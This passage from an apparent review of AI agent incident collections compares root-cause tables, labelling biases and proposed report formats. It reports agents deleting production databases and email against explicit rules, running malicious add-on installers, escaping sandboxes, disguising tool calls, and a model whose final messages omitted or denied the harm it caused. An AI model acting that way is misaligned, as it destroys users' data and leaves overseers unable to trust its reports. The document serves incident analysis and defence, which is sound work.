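| Unchecked authority | 27 | 29–44% | Tool gateway, which carries out high-impact calls without a limit | Tool gateway or human approver |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 21–45% | Sandbox or network with a way out | Network limits that the agent cannot change |
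| Wrong target | 25 | 17–21% | Credentials that open the wrong target as well as the right one | Credential store |
| Untrusted component | 21 | 49–73% | The program that loads tools and add-ons | The loader, and the gateway at each call |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0–30% | Tool gateway, which has no record of the user's limit | Tool gateway |
| Fabrication | 6 | 0–20% | The person or program that relies on the output | A check before anyone acts on the output |
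| Failure escalation | 2 | 0–17% | Orchestrator, which keeps trying after an error | A limit on retries and a stop command |
| Manipulation | 1 | 0% | Tool gateway, which acts on a stranger's persuasion | Tool gateway, with a check on identity |

Wrong target, unchecked authority and instruction disregard caused 51 of the 72 cases in the wild. On this reading, all three can be traced to the tool gateway or the credentials it uses, as can the OpenClaw assistant's deletion of its user's email.

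The harm rates also give teams reason to keep attackers in their threat models. Malicious tools and add-ons caused more harm than any other root cause, even though all five models did better against untrusted instructions than in the replications with no attacker. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in all three of its main sessions because the user had asked it to install the add-on, so a filter for injected instructions would have had little to detect.

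The catalogue's labelling favours causes close to the model. If a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits. In the Replit deletion, the agent broke an explicit rule, acted on the wrong database and used access that nobody had limited. Any of these three causes could be the label, but they would choose the missing limit last. Unchecked authority therefore contributed to at least the 27 incidents labelled with it. When another model relabelled the 72 cases in the wild, it gave the same root cause in only 55.

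Leaving out failures of vendor infrastructure has a similar effect. If a permission service breaks and an agent's harmless request deletes something, the catalogue may not include the event. A reader could conclude that most agent incidents are errors of judgement by a model, but the selection rules only admit incidents in which an agent's decision was part of the cause.

The experiments partly correct this. The incident copy and the control use the same model and task, and usually differ in the agent's surroundings, such as a shared database or a path to live files. The study's advice to builders also concerns architecture. It recommends keeping production credentials where the agent cannot use them and requiring approval for destructive commands and payments.

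### Other collections of incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They agree with Wang and colleagues that demonstrations and cases of real harm are different populations. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of their records, and only 5 of those involved harm to anyone.

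Of the 81 registry records in which a generative AI agent's action did real harm, only 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. At least part of the gap arises because the registry includes attackers who operate agents themselves, whom Wang and colleagues exclude as malicious owners. The finding that most real harm has no attacker therefore holds for agents working for well-meaning owners, but may not hold for agents in general.

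Neither percentage measures how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The figures also depend heavily on who publishes incidents. When Kumar and colleagues remove the records from a single research website, the share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary use, without an attacker. They rated 326 of these high or critical. Destructive operations appear in 134 of the failures but in none of the 185 research papers they reviewed. Invented software packages appear in six of the papers and one failure. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six agent frameworks from the search because most of the issues there concerned tools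 and local environments instead of the model. That suited their question, but it left out reports about the parts of an agent system that surround the model.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each case by the level of oversight that would have caught or stopped it, and this grade is closer to a control point than a category is. It judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR began the collection for a report covering February and March 2026. That was before the Hugging Face break-in, in which some agents disguised their tool calls.

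Collections that record only categories help an engineer much less. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* maps more than 7,000 entries to OWASP, NIST and ATLAS, but its main table has no column for the component that failed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives the main cause of the Replit deletion as "AI" and files it under "lack of capability or robustness". Its description does not mention the shared database. A reader would probably conclude that Replit needed a better model, but the company's main repair was to separate the databases. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which AI software partly wrote, even calls the data loss permanent.

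### What an incident report should record

Better labels alone would not fix this, because the public reports often lack the facts. Kumar and colleagues could not tell from their sources how the controls had performed in 390 of 487 records, or what access the tools had in any of them. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the system's standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action. An agent's own account is not a reliable substitute. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

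A September 2026 proposal lists what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. Several entries on their list would help an analyst locate a failure:

- the trust boundaries in the design;
- the tools the agent could use, and the calls it actually made, with their arguments and results;
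- the identity and access tokens behind each action;
- the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started it;
- the origin of outside data, and everything the agent read or changed;
- the planned arrangement of agents, and the one that actually ran.

For the email assistant, the delegation chain and the origin of the data would together show that a stranger's email had led to a lookup made with the company's key. For Replit, the trust boundaries and the list of changes would have shown that nothing separated development from live data.

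But the proposal covers only security incidents, in which somebody attacks the agent, so it would exclude the Replit deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues say their description of the agent could also be used for accidents. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 62 of the 72 cases in the wild had no attacker, so a reporting scheme that omits accidents would miss most of them. The list also has no separate entry for the control that should have stopped the action, or for what the operator repaired afterwards.

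Privacy is a harder problem because full logs can contain personal data, trade secrets and working credentials. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that no entry identifies a company. Such a report might record "data disclosure through an assistant" but omit that the screen loaded images automatically, and several replications needed that kind of detail to work. They also suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce an incident and for courts. The operator would then keep the full record and publish only part of it, but it has to start logging before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who plants text in an agent's memory can wait longer than that.
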